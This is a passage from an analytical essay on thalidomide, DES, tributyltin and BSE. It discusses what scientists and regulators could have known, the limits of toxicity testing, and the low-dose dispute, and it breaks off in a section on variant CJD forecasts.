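The German obstetrician Paul Zweifel showed in the 1870s that chloroform passes through the placenta from mother to child. Defenders of thalidomide have nevertheless argued that scientists in the 1950s did not know a drug could do this, and Harbingers' Magazine repeats the claim.

By the 1950s, researchers had already caused birth defects in animals by changing the mother's diet. In the 1930s, Fred Hale fed sows a diet without vitamin A, and they had piglets without eyes. Many doctors at the time assumed that malformations were hereditary. Warkany, who later doubted the case against thalidomide, reported in 1940 that rats on a deficient diet had young with skeletal defects.

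The following year Norman Gregg, an eye doctor in Sydney, linked cataracts in newborns to rubella in their mothers early in pregnancy. Rubella is usually mild in adults, so anyone who knew of Gregg's work had a reason to doubt the assumption behind Grünenthal's claim, that something harmless to the mother must be harmless to the fetus.

There was also evidence that drugs could harm fetuses. In 1952 the American doctor J. B. Thiersch described malformed fetuses in women he had given aminopterin, which blocks the vitamin folic acid, to end their pregnancies. By the end of the decade, experts agreed that some synthetic hormones could masculinise female fetuses, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021).

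These examples don't show that thalidomide's effect was obvious. Aminopterin is a powerful poison, and doctors continued to regard sex hormones, including DES, as safe. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn also say that research on birth defects was weak in West Germany, where paediatricians were more concerned with infection and malnutrition. The knowledge existed, but it had little influence on how doctors prescribed drugs or how companies tested them.

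### Would a test have found it?

At least one company was already doing breeding tests. Frank Berger described the sedative meprobamate in 1954, three years before thalidomide went on sale as Contergan. He fed it to rats for months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the young, which were normal. Grünenthal maintains that it tested thalidomide by the standards of the time. Berger's work shows that breeding tests were practicable, though one example cannot prove that they were standard.

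A similar test of thalidomide would probably have given a warning, though not a clear one. In the two years after the withdrawal, about 20 papers reported that rats on the drug had smaller litters because embryos had died in the womb. Malformed young were less common. A company might have seen the smaller litters as a fertility problem. A test on mice could have shown nothing. The drug also breaks down quickly in neutral or alkaline water, so some researchers may have unknowingly tested its inactive remains.

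Thalidomide's effect was much clearer in rabbits. In April 1962, five months after the withdrawal, Somers reported that rabbits given the drug had young with shortened limbs. Britain had set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs by 1963, and an industry panel soon recommended fetal tests at three doses in rabbits as well as in rats or mice. Botting has no doubt that these tests would have caught thalidomide. That is probably right, but the panel made its recommendation after Somers's result, so it is not a fair guide to what a careful company would have done in 1956.

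*Are animal models predictive for humans?* goes further and argues that even today's animal data would not have informed the decision to release the drug. It cites Karnofsky's law, which holds that any drug can cause birth defects in the right animal at the right time. If so, harm in rabbits is weak evidence of harm in people. This is a serious objection to banning a drug because of one animal result. But Grünenthal could have sold thalidomide with a warning against taking it in pregnancy. Few pregnant women would have been much worse off without a sedative, and the lack of any test was reason enough to warn them.

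Later safeguards did not always work. From 1964 to 1973 the German Research Foundation followed 14,800 pregnancies, partly to look for other harmful drugs, but identified none. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn point out that the analysis left out women who kept taking prescription medicines and those with gynaecological illnesses, who together accounted for 59 per cent of the pregnancies.

### Frances Kelsey

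The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 12 September 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide. Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer in her first year there, and her colleagues found the safety data inadequate. She asked for more evidence each time the company resubmitted its application, but never formally rejected the drug.

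In February 1961 the FDA learned of the nerve damage, which became Kelsey's main concern. It also led her to ask about pregnancy, because the company had proposed the drug for pregnant women with insomnia but had no data on its safety for them. The question was a natural one for Kelsey, who had studied in the 1940s how pregnant rabbits and their embryos break down quinine. She had no evidence of birth defects, and neither Lenz nor McBride had yet published any. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. It had already given samples to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, and a few American children were affected.

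Her decision supports the European Environment Agency's suggestion that regulators who find one harmful property should suspect others. But it depended partly on evidence of nerve damage, which came to light because Europeans had been taking thalidomide for a year or more. A regulator in the first country to approve the drug would not have had that warning.

### Ignorance or a question left unasked?

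There is no record of anyone proposing before 1957 that thalidomide would harm a fetus, but researchers already knew that some drugs could. Harm to the fetus from a new sedative was therefore an uncertainty, not a case of ignorance, although nobody had thought of missing limbs.

Existing knowledge gave people a reason to test the drug on pregnant animals, or to advise pregnant women to avoid it. It was not enough to predict the limb defects from the drug's chemistry, since cereblon's role was discovered only in 2010. The harm was therefore conceivable, although people had not conceived of it. By contrast, nobody in 1930 had a reason to test the effect of CFCs on ozone.

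The decision-makers could easily have obtained the relevant knowledge. Berger's paper was in a leading pharmacology journal, and the rubella findings were well known. It is less clear whether Grünenthal's researchers had read them, but a company selling a drug to pregnant women had every reason to look. From June 1961, the ignorance was also partly institutional. McBride told Distillers' representatives in Australia of his suspicions, but by Botting's account the London office did not receive his warning until 21 November, five months after his hospital had stopped using the drug.

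## What did DES and tributyltin do that standard safety tests could not show?

DES damaged the developing reproductive organs of fetuses and gave some daughters exposed in the womb a rare cancer about twenty years later, long after any ordinary test of the drug would have ended. Tributyltin made female sea snails grow penises at roughly a thousandth of the concentration that early toxicity tests had suggested was harmful. Both substances interfere with hormones, an effect now called endocrine disruption. The two histories mostly support the criticism that testers looked for the wrong effects or at the wrong time of life. They give less support to some researchers' broader claim that such substances can do more harm at low doses than at high ones.

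### How a test sets a safe dose

To set a limit for a chemical in food, toxicologists usually give groups of animals different doses and find the highest dose that causes no visible harm, the no-observed-adverse-effect level or NOAEL. They then divide it by a safety factor, typically 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another ten for some people being more sensitive than others:

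acceptable daily intake = NOAEL ÷ 100

If rats tolerate 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. Toxicologists don't normally test that lower dose. They assume that a smaller dose never has a larger effect, and that doses below some threshold have no effect because the body can cope with them.

The threshold is less certain for substances that mimic hormones. The body's cells are already responding to its own oestrogen. A substance that mimics oestrogen adds to that response, so even a small amount may have some effect.

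The time of exposure also matters. In an adult, many effects of a hormone fade once the hormone is gone. In an embryo, hormones help determine how organs form, so their effects can be permanent. Tests on adult animals can miss these permanent effects completely, as can tests that dose pregnant animals but examine the young only at birth. The European Environment Agency argues that for chemicals that harm development, the timing of the dose matters more than its size. Thalidomide fits that description fairly well, because it caused its typical limb defects only when taken during a period of about two weeks in pregnancy.

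A more controversial possibility is that the curve changes direction, which toxicologists call a non-monotonic dose-response relation. This can happen when a substance has two opposing effects and one of them starts at a much lower dose. Suppose that the net effect *E* of a dose *d* is

*E* = *d*/(1 + *d*) − *d*/(100 + *d*)

At a dose of 10 the effect is 0.82. At a dose of 1,000 it is 0.09, because the second process has almost cancelled the first. Someone who tested 1,000, saw little effect and assumed that 10 must be safer would be wrong. Some breast cancer cells respond to oestrogen a little like this in the laboratory. They multiply faster as it rises from very low levels, but die at concentrations high enough to poison them.

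### A treatment that did not work

The British chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made DES in 1938. It was cheap and could be taken by mouth. In Boston, George and Olive Smith thought that women miscarried because they produced too little of certain hormones, and that DES could correct this. In the 1940s they reported fewer miscarriages among women who took it. However, *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* points out that they did not choose the comparison group at random and that the study was not blind. Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, also reports that the laboratory test they relied on did not measure progesterone, the hormone that DES was supposed to raise.

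William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago gave DES to 840 pregnant women and a placebo to 806 others, and neither the women nor their doctors knew who had received which. In 1953 they reported that DES had not reduced miscarriages or premature births. Their trial was one of four in the early 1950s that found no benefit, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011).

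Doctors prescribed DES less after these trials, but many did not stop. They may have still believed that DES helped women at high risk, because Dieckmann's patients were generally healthy, whereas the Smiths had treated women with bleeding or earlier miscarriages. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* suggests that people overlooked the trial because the Smiths' theory was so widely accepted. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million American mothers and children were exposed between 1940 and 1971.

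### The daughters

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw seven young women with vaginal cancer. The hospital had never recorded the disease in a woman under 50 before. Most of the tumours were clear-cell adenocarcinomas, which are rare even in older women.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, compared these seven women and one patient from elsewhere with 32 women who did not have the cancer. For each patient they chose four controls born in the same hospital within five days of her. They then asked all the mothers about the pregnancy, including drugs, bleeding, smoking and X-rays. The main differences were:

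| | Patients (8) | Controls (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mother took DES in this pregnancy | 7 | 0 |
| Mother had lost an earlier pregnancy | 6 | 5 |
| Mother bled during this pregnancy | 3 | 1 |

Chance is a very poor explanation of the first row, even though it covers only forty women. Each patient was grouped with four controls. In seven of the groups, exactly one woman had been exposed to DES, and it was always the patient. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the probability of this would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

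Doctors gave DES mainly to women who had bled or miscarried, so it was hard to tell whether the drug or the troubled pregnancies had caused the cancer. Herbst and his co-authors were cautious about this and asked for more patients and for animal experiments. Later evidence pointed to DES. Researchers reproduced much of the damage in rodents. They also traced daughters of women in the Chicago trial and found far more benign glandular tissue in the vagina among those whose mothers had taken DES than among those whose mothers had taken a placebo. The trial had assigned the treatment without regard to the women's histories, so troubled pregnancies could not easily explain the difference.

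The Food and Drug Administration warned doctors in November 1971 not to prescribe DES in pregnancy. Some European doctors continued until 1978.

About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, which the National Cancer Institute puts at around 40 times the normal risk. The average age at diagnosis was 19. Other harms were much more common. By age 45, 53 per cent of exposed daughters had had a premature delivery, compared with 18 per cent of other women. The figures were 33 and 15 per cent for infertility, and 16 and 2 per cent for second-trimester miscarriage. Many of the daughters had an abnormally shaped uterus, which helps explain these problems.

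Sons exposed to DES more often have undescended testicles and cysts near the testicles, but they are not less fertile. Evidence is mixed on whether exposed sons have more testicular cancer and whether exposed daughters have more breast cancer after 40. For breast cancer, two American studies found about twice the usual risk, a European study found no increase, and a 2019 follow-up of the American women found that the difference had shrunk.

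Harm to grandchildren is possible but much less certain. A girl's egg cells begin to form before she is born, so DES may have reached the cells that later became the grandchildren. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* describes more tumours of the reproductive tract in third-generation mice. Some human studies have found irregular periods in granddaughters and slightly more birth defects, but often from small numbers of cases. *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* (Titus, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) found no link between DES exposure and cancer overall, breast cancer or severe precancerous changes of the cervix in granddaughters. The study relied on the women's own reports, and most granddaughters are still too young for many cancers.

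### What a good trial could have found

The babies in the Smiths' study looked normal at birth. Even a trial that followed them for twenty years might have missed the cancer. Dieckmann's 840 treated women would have had about 420 daughters. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one case among them is

1 − 0.999⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.34

So the trial would probably have found none. It would have detected the 35-percentage-point difference in premature deliveries, but only if someone had kept in touch with the daughters until they had children of their own.

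Doctors first linked DES to harm through a very rare condition, as happened with thalidomide. They looked for more common damage, such as infertility and premature birth, only afterwards.

### The oysters of Arcachon

Barnacles and weed on a hull slow a ship and make it burn more fuel. Tributyltin (TBT) kills them more effectively than copper. Manufacturers began adding TBT to marine paint in the 1960s, and by the end of the 1970s paints containing it had much of the market.

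Arcachon Bay, on the French Atlantic coast, was an important oyster-farming area and popular with owners of small boats. In the agency's chapter *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, Santillo, Johnston and Langston describe what happened as the number of boats doubled from 7,500 to 15,000. In 1976 the oysters spawned normally but few of the larvae survived, and most later spawnings also failed. Many adult oysters grew shells so thick and deformed, some almost round, that nobody would buy them. Annual production fell from between 10,000 and 15,000 tonnes to 3,000 tonnes by 1981.

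A sign of trouble appeared in 1970, six years before the oysters failed, when observers noticed male organs on female oyster drills, a kind of snail. The snails then almost disappeared from the bay, but they eat oysters, so the farmers had little reason to mind.

In January 1982 France became the first country to ban TBT paint on boats under 25 metres. Chemists could not yet measure TBT in seawater well, and the first reliable survey of Arcachon Bay came out only in 1986. The oyster beds recovered by the mid-1980s. The European Environment Agency later counted the French ban among the few precautionary actions in its 34 case studies, although it dated the ban to 1984. Santillo and his co-authors argue instead that no government's action on TBT was precautionary, because each one followed extensive damage. Their description fits Arcachon better, because the government acted before it had full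 proof but after the oyster industry had collapsed.

### Male organs in female snails

Stephen Blaber reported in 1970 that some female dogwhelks in Plymouth Sound, in south-west England, had a small penis. The condition was much more common near the harbour. B. S. Smith described it in American mud snails the following year and named it imposex. In severe cases the new male tissue blocks the opening through which the snail lays her eggs, so a population can die out while the adults still look healthy.

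For about ten years nobody knew the cause. Smith then exposed female mud snails to TBT in the laboratory, and they developed male organs, a condition called imposex. Field studies supported this result. In 1986 Bryan and his colleagues found imposex in every dogwhelk population they examined in south-west England, with the worst cases near ports and marinas. Imposex had increased in Plymouth Sound as the use of TBT paint grew, and snails with more tin compounds in their tissues were more severely affected. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) regards the effects of TBT on snails and oysters as the strongest evidence of endocrine disruption in the marine environment.

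TBT causes harm at much lower concentrations than regulators had thought. They had relied mainly on acute tests, which measure how much of a substance kills animals within a few days. On that evidence, Britain set a target in 1985 of 20 nanograms per litre, about one gram in 20 Olympic swimming pools, and considered it protective.

| TBT in seawater (nanograms per litre) | Significance |
|---|---|
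| 0.5 | Imposex begins in dogwhelks |
| 2 | British standard from 1989 |
| 3–5 | Some female dogwhelks become sterile |
| 10 | Almost all female dogwhelks become sterile |
| 20 | British target of 1985 |
| Over 100 | Common in marinas in summer during the 1980s |
| 1,000 and above | Range in which acute tests suggested that harm begins |

*Recovery from TBT pollution in English Channel environments* gives the figure of 0.5 and also reports that many dogwhelk populations on the south coast of England died out before the law changed. Even if every harbour had met the 1985 target, the snails would not have survived there for long.

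Researchers took longer to work out how TBT causes imposex. Most now think it switches on the retinoid X receptor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, although the steps between the receptor and the new organ are not all clear. Japanese researchers proposed this explanation in 2004. They injected female rock snails with a natural substance that activates the receptor, and the snails grew penises without any TBT. The leading theory in the 1990s was that TBT blocks aromatase, an enzyme that turns the male hormone testosterone into oestrogen, so that testosterone builds up. This would explain the symptoms, and snails with imposex did often have high testosterone. But later searches did not find the aromatase gene in molluscs, and it is doubtful whether snails use these hormones as vertebrates do.

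### A chemical that stayed in the mud

Early studies suggested that TBT would break down within days, which was about right for sunlit surface water rich in nutrients. But TBT also sticks to particles and sinks, and in mud without oxygen its half-life can be several years. After ten weeks, about 0.1 per cent of the TBT would remain if its half-life were one week, compared with 94 per cent if it were two years.

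Regulators also assumed that large ships mattered less than yachts because large ships spend most of their time far from shore. But ships call at ports, and cleaning the hull of one naval frigate released an estimated 100 grams of TBT in a readily available form, enough to bring 100 million cubic metres of water to 1 nanogram per litre. In the 1990s researchers found imposex in whelks from the open North Sea, most often along busy shipping routes. Japan had banned TBT paint completely but still had contaminated coasts, probably in part because of foreign ships.

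In 1994 the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, decided that tributyltin (TBT) needed no further controls. It changed its mind within a few years, and a 2001 treaty, which took effect in 2008, banned TBT on all ships. Since then imposex has declined markedly around much of north-west Europe, and dogwhelks have returned to many shores where they had died out. Recovery is slower near some ports because old sediment still releases TBT. Some of the replacement paints contained Irgarol, a weedkiller that turned out to harm marine plants.

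### The dispute over low doses

Scientists broadly agree about the effects of DES and tributyltin, but they disagree about whether many common chemicals have similar effects at the much lower doses most people receive.

Early in this dispute, in 1997, Frederick vom Saal and his colleagues reported that male mice exposed to a very low dose of DES before birth had enlarged prostates, while those exposed to a high dose had smaller ones. Two industry-backed teams repeated the experiment with more mice and did not find the enlargement.

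Laura Vandenberg and eleven other researchers, including vom Saal, reviewed hundreds of studies in *Endocrine Reviews* in 2012 and concluded more broadly that low-dose effects and dose-response curves that change direction are common among hormone-like chemicals. If so, regulators cannot work out what a low dose does from tests at high doses. Critics such as the toxicologists Lorenz Rhomberg and Julie Goodman replied that the reviewers had collected positive findings without weighing each study's quality or giving enough attention to experiments that found no effect. This is a serious problem, since a search through thousands of results will turn up some odd curves by chance. But a standard study with only three or four doses could easily miss a curve that really does change direction.

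Most of the argument has been about bisphenol A (BPA), a weakly oestrogenic chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans. The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume has a chapter on BPA, subtitled "contested science, divergent safety evaluations". Ana Soto, one of the chapter's two authors, also co-wrote Vandenberg's review.

US government agencies tried to settle the matter with the CLARITY-BPA study. Government scientists ran a large conventional experiment that gave rats one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram, starting before birth. Dosing stopped at weaning for some rats and continued for up to two years for others. University researchers examined animals or tissues from the same experiment with their own, often more sensitive, methods, so differences in rats or doses could not explain any disagreement between the two groups' results.

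The two sides still disagreed. The 2018 government report found few effects, most of them at the highest dose. But among rats whose dosing had stopped at weaning, those on the lowest dose had significantly more mammary tumours than untreated rats, and those on higher doses did not. Government scientists thought this was probably chance, because the tumours did not increase with dose and the study had made many comparisons. Several of the university researchers pointed out that they had predicted this pattern, and reported other changes at the lowest dose in the brain, prostate and ovaries. The result cannot settle the disagreement, because each side interpreted it using its own assumption about dose-response curves. Another experiment with many more rats at the lowest doses might settle it.

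In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. Almost everyone in Europe was consuming more than the new limit. EFSA based the limit on an increase in a type of immune cell in mice exposed to BPA early in life. It thought this increase could lead to allergic or autoimmune disease.

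Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment objected that a change in the number of these cells is not a disease, and that no one had shown it leads to disease in people. The institute set its own limit at 200 nanograms, based on lower sperm counts in rats. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA's method. These objections seem strong as criticism of EFSA's exact limit, though the German limit was itself 20 times lower than EFSA's old one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration concluded in 2018 that BPA was safe in its permitted food uses.

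In December 2024, while regulators still disagreed, the European Union banned BPA in most materials that touch food. It gave manufacturers until July 2026 to comply for most products and until 2028 for some kinds of cans and packaging.

### Was the dose-response assumption wrong?

Dose-response reasoning mostly holds for the harms that DES and TBT are known to have caused. Higher concentrations of TBT caused more severe imposex, and this pattern was seen down to about half a nanogram per litre. The acute tests were misleading because they measured death within days, and TBT can sterilise female snails at concentrations far too low to kill them.

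Women took DES at very high doses for an oestrogen. The Smiths' schedule started at 5 milligrams a day and rose to 125 milligrams late in pregnancy. The mothers tolerated it well, apart from a slightly higher risk of breast cancer later. The same treatment harmed the fetus because its reproductive organs were still forming, which explains the difference without a dose-response curve that changes direction.

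The threshold assumption is harder to defend, at least for substances that add to the body's own hormones. The European Environment Agency also reasonably argues that if timing matters more than dose, a study can fail to find a steady rise in harm with dose even though the chemical is the cause. But this argument could be used to dismiss evidence against almost any suspicion, so it needs independent support, such as a known mechanism or a repeatable experiment.

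Toxicologists have widened their tests since then. In a standard rat study that the OECD adopted in 2011, they dose the parents, follow the young into adulthood and check for hormonal effects. The study would probably detect a drug like DES. But toxicologists check for genital abnormalities partly because they learned from DES to look for them, and a new substance may have an effect that the study doesn't check for.

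### What people could have known

When doctors began giving DES to pregnant women in the 1940s, no one seems to have suggested that it would cause cancer in their daughters, so the European Environment Agency is right to call the cancer a surprise. Damage to the daughters' reproductive organs was easier to foresee. Around 1940, R. R. Greene and his colleagues in Chicago reported that oestrogens given to pregnant rats deformed the sexual organs of their young. Others had already produced mammary tumours in mice with oestrogen, but predicting cancer in a daughter twenty years later would have been a much bolder guess. The Smiths specialised in hormones and could have read these papers, but most doctors who prescribed DES probably had not.

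The gap in knowledge narrowed further in 1963, when Thelma Dunn and A. W. Green of the National Cancer Institute reported cancer of the cervix and other abnormalities in mice given DES as newborns. A newborn mouse's reproductive tract is about as developed as that of a human fetus. Doctors continued to prescribe DES for eight more years. They already had enough reason to stop without this result, because trials had shown that the drug did not work, and a treatment with no benefit cannot justify even a small unknown risk.

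Among TBT's effects, harm to oysters was easy to imagine in the 1960s. Paint makers chose TBT because it kills marine animals, and researchers had already tried it as a poison for the freshwater snails that spread bilharzia, a parasitic disease. Snails, like oysters, are molluscs. The paint makers knew much of this but apparently expected the sea to dilute the paint and break it down.

The European Environment Agency writes that nobody envisaged the build-up of TBT in top predators, which researchers later found in porpoises and dolphins. Scientists already knew about DDT and PCBs in food chains when TBT paint became popular, but they did not apply that knowledge to TBT. In contrast, nobody had described imposex before 1970, and no known property of tin compounds suggested that they could change a snail's sex organs. Biologists could find it only by looking at the snails, and they recognised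 it early in Plymouth because they already knew what the local dogwhelks normally looked like.

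## Why did British officials judge BSE unlikely to infect people?

British officials judged BSE unlikely to infect people because they took it for a form of scrapie, a sheep disease that had apparently never harmed anyone who ate mutton. They had almost no evidence about BSE itself. But when government vets first diagnosed the disease in 1986, they recognised that it might pass to people. This harm was therefore an uncertainty from the start of the known epidemic, which is hard to reconcile with the European Environment Agency's use of BSE as an example of societal ignorance.

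### An infection without genes

BSE, scrapie and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) are transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, fatal diseases that leave the brain full of tiny holes. Symptoms can take years or decades to appear after infection. CJD, the best-known of these diseases in humans, is rare. The review *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* suggests that the usual form kills 1.5 to 2 people per million a year.

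Most researchers now attribute these diseases to prions. A prion is a misfolded version of a protein that the brain makes all the time. When it meets a normal copy, the normal copy refolds into the same wrong shape:

normal + misfolded → 2 misfolded

While the brain keeps making the protein, the number of misfolded copies can grow exponentially. If it doubled every three months, it would rise about a thousandfold in two and a half years and a millionfold in five, which helps explain why an animal can look healthy for so long. The prion has no genes of its own, and the animal's gene supplies the protein. The immune system doesn't treat the prion as foreign, so an infected animal makes no antibodies that a blood test could detect.

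Biologists were slow to accept this because every infectious agent they understood multiplied by copying its nucleic acid, DNA or RNA. In the 1960s Tikvah Alper and her colleagues in London exposed scrapie to doses of ultraviolet light and radiation that should have destroyed any nucleic acid, but it stayed infectious. In 1967 the mathematician John Griffith suggested ways in which a protein alone could multiply, one of them close to the modern theory. He argued that this would not break the rules of genetics, because the sheep would already have the gene for the protein. The American neurologist Stanley Prusiner then purified the agent and found that treatments that damage proteins weakened it, while treatments that damage nucleic acids did not. He named it the prion in 1982.

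Critics of Prusiner's view that a protein alone causes scrapie reasonably objected that the disease comes in several strains. These kill the same kind of mouse after different periods and keep their characteristics as they pass from mouse to mouse. In viruses and bacteria, such differences come from genes. Prusiner's supporters now reply that the protein can misfold in several ways and that each shape reproduces itself. In 1993 Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich reported that mice without the gene for the protein could not get scrapie. A virus might conceivably need the protein to infect a cell, but researchers have not found one in decades of searching.

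### Cattle remains in cattle feed

Renderers cook slaughterhouse waste, separate the fat and grind the rest into meat and bone meal, a cheap source of protein for animal feed. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter on BSE in the 2001 volume, traces the practice back to at least the beginning of the twentieth century.

The cooking used in rendering kills bacteria and most viruses. Prions can survive it because the misfolded protein packs tightly and resists heat, and because the surrounding fat and dried tissue protect it further. When researchers tested rendering methods in the 1990s, steam under pressure at 133°C worked best, but most British plants cooked at ordinary pressure. A calf can also catch BSE from very little infected tissue. In one experiment, a milligram of infected brain was enough.

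Recycling therefore multiplied the disease. If each infected cow infected ten others through feed over five years, one infected cow in 1970 would lead to 1,000 new infections by 1985 and 10,000 by 1990. These illustrative figures show how BSE could spread for more than ten years before vets noticed it. British vets eventually confirmed more than 180,000 cases, about 37,000 of them in 1992.

John Wilesmith, an epidemiologist at the agriculture ministry, identified cattle feed as the source of BSE in 1987. He thought that scrapie, a sheep disease, had begun to survive rendering after the industry stopped using solvents to extract fat. Lord Phillips, who led a public inquiry into BSE that reported in October 2000, accepted that feed had spread the disease but not that it had started as scrapie. In The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'*,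 he describes BSE as "a new, and more potent disease than scrapie". The origin of BSE is not known for certain, but his inquiry thought that it had probably begun in the early 1970s, perhaps with a mutation in a single animal.

### What the agent was, and whether people could catch it

In 1986 scientists still disagreed about what caused scrapie, and nobody knew whether BSE could infect people. The second question could be studied without settling the first, because researchers can learn whether a disease passes between species by feeding animals infected tissue, or injecting them with it, and waiting to see whether they fall ill, even if they don't know what the agent is.

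Carleton Gajdusek and his colleagues had done this with kuru, a disease of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Prospect compares kuru with BSE because both spread through a kind of cannibalism. In 1966 the group reported that chimpanzees injected with brain tissue from kuru victims had fallen ill. In 1980 members of the group reported that squirrel monkeys had caught kuru, CJD and scrapie by eating infected tissue, so scrapie could infect at least one primate through food. But someone who fully accepted Prusiner's theory in 1986 would still have had no way to work out whether people could catch BSE.

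Ignorance about the infectious agent made BSE harder to control. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out that no test could identify infected cattle before they showed symptoms. Nobody knew which parts of a cow were free of infection, or whether any dose was too small to matter.

### The scrapie analogy

Officials had some reason to think BSE was unlikely to infect people. British sheep had carried scrapie for at least 200 years, yet CJD was about as common in Britain as in Australia and New Zealand, which had no scrapie. This is fairly good evidence that people rarely, if ever, catch scrapie from food.

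To apply it to BSE, officials also had to assume that BSE came from scrapie and that the agent had not changed on its way through cattle. Let *a* be the probability that both assumptions were true, and *b* the probability that people could catch BSE if either was false. If scrapie itself never infects people, the probability that people could catch BSE is

*P* = (1 − *a*) × *b*

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, *P* is 10 per cent. For *P* to be 1 per cent with the same *b*, officials would have had to be 98 per cent sure of their assumptions. Nobody had a sound basis for choosing *a* or *b*, and the available evidence did not support 98 per cent confidence. Kimberlin and colleagues reported in 1987 that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, it was impossible to predict which other species it could infect.

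Some officials recognised that people might be at risk. Early in 1988 a senior official in the ministry's animal health group told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". At a meeting that May, a group that included senior government advisers reasoned from scrapie and CJD that BSE might well infect people, although others used the scrapie analogy to argue the opposite.

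The ministry was responsible both for protecting consumers and for promoting the farming and food industries. In the first half of 1987 it restricted information about BSE even within its own veterinary service. It did not tell the government's Chief Medical Officer until March 1988, about 17 months after learning of the disease, and then only because ministers wanted his support for leaving sick cattle in the food supply.

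### The Southwood committee

The Chief Medical Officer insisted on independent advice, and the government appointed a small committee under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee demanded that farmers stop sending visibly sick cattle for food. By then vets had recorded about 1,200 cases, and people had probably eaten most of those animals.

In February 1989 the committee reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. It warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong, and that it might take ten years or more to be sure. The committee also expected no more than about 20,000 cases in cattle, roughly a ninth of the eventual number. It had assumed that cattle would not pass the disease on, a poor assumption while farmers might still be feeding infected cattle to other cattle.

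The committee did not ask for a general ban on eating the brains of apparently healthy cattle, although some were certain to be infected. Southwood explained in 1996 that the members had thought such a ban "a no-goer", because the ministry already found their other proposals "pretty revolutionary". Their advice was based on both the science and their view of what was politically possible, but ministers presented it to the public as purely scientific.

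The government banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food in November 1989. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that people had eaten 30,000 infected cattle since the middle of 1988, counting only animals at least halfway through the average incubation period. The ban reduced exposure but could not end it, because it exempted calves under six months old and officials left out other tissues, such as nerves and lymph nodes, that were likely to carry the BSE agent but were too difficult to remove.

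In May 1990 the government's new advisory committee on these diseases told policymakers that they could not justify saying there was no risk. In June the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told the House of Commons that there was clear scientific evidence that British beef was "perfectly safe". Such claims also made it harder to improve the controls. In February 1990 environmental health officers, who knew from slaughterhouses how easily brain got onto the meat, asked for a rule that workers remove the head meat before splitting the skull. The rule would have cost very little, but officials persuaded ministers not to introduce it, partly because it might prompt questions about spinal cords.

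### Experiments that began late

Several cheap studies could have tested the analogy with scrapie early. The ministry did not begin studying whether cows pass BSE to their calves until 1989, although shepherds and vets already knew that ewes pass scrapie to their lambs. The first British experiment to test whether cattle fed scrapie would develop BSE began in 1996. The European Environment Agency says that nobody had surveyed infected but healthy-looking cattle entering the food supply, even as the government cited the lack of evidence of harm.

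American researchers had meanwhile injected scrapie into the brains of cattle. They reported in 1994 that the animals fell ill, but that the damage did not look like BSE. In a later experiment, cattle that swallowed scrapie stayed healthy. These results cast doubt on Wilesmith's theory but did not disprove it, because American strains of scrapie may differ from British ones. Even if started promptly, such experiments would have taken several years, so they could not have guided the first British decisions, though they might have weakened officials' confidence in the early 1990s.

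In 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a cat in Bristol, and more cases followed. The most likely source was the cats' food. Cats do not catch scrapie, so BSE was no longer behaving like scrapie, whatever its origin. The discovery removed most of the reason for thinking that people weren't susceptible, though it didn't show that they were.

### Variant CJD

In 1995 doctors began to see CJD in unusually young people. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new form of the disease, now called variant CJD, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The patients were all under 45, whereas ordinary CJD mostly affects people in their sixties or older. The patients' brains also showed a different pattern of damage.

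The first evidence that BSE caused variant CJD was circumstantial. The disease had appeared in the country with by far the most BSE, about ten years after the cattle epidemic began. One of the scientists who first described it told Prospect that they could not be absolutely sure of the link when they published. Better evidence came in 1997 from an experiment by Moira Bruce and her colleagues in Edinburgh. They injected mice with tissue from cattle with BSE or from people with variant CJD. Both groups of mice fell ill after similar periods and had the same pattern of brain damage, unlike mice that received scrapie or ordinary CJD.

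### How many people would die?

After March 1996, few scientists doubted that people could catch BSE, but nobody could say how many had. The later forecasts are a good example of uncertainty in its strict sense. Simon Cousens, John Collinge, Azra Ghani and Alain-Jacques Valleron, most of them with colleagues, published these estimates of the total:

| Year | Forecaster | Expected cases or deaths |
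|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Cousens | 75 to 80,000 |
| 1999 | Collinge | 100 to 1 million |
| 2000 | Ghani | 63 to 136,000 |
| 2001 | Valleron | 205, with an upper limit of 403 |

The ranges were so wide because the forecasters didn't know the latency. If most people were infected at about the same time, the eventual total is roughly

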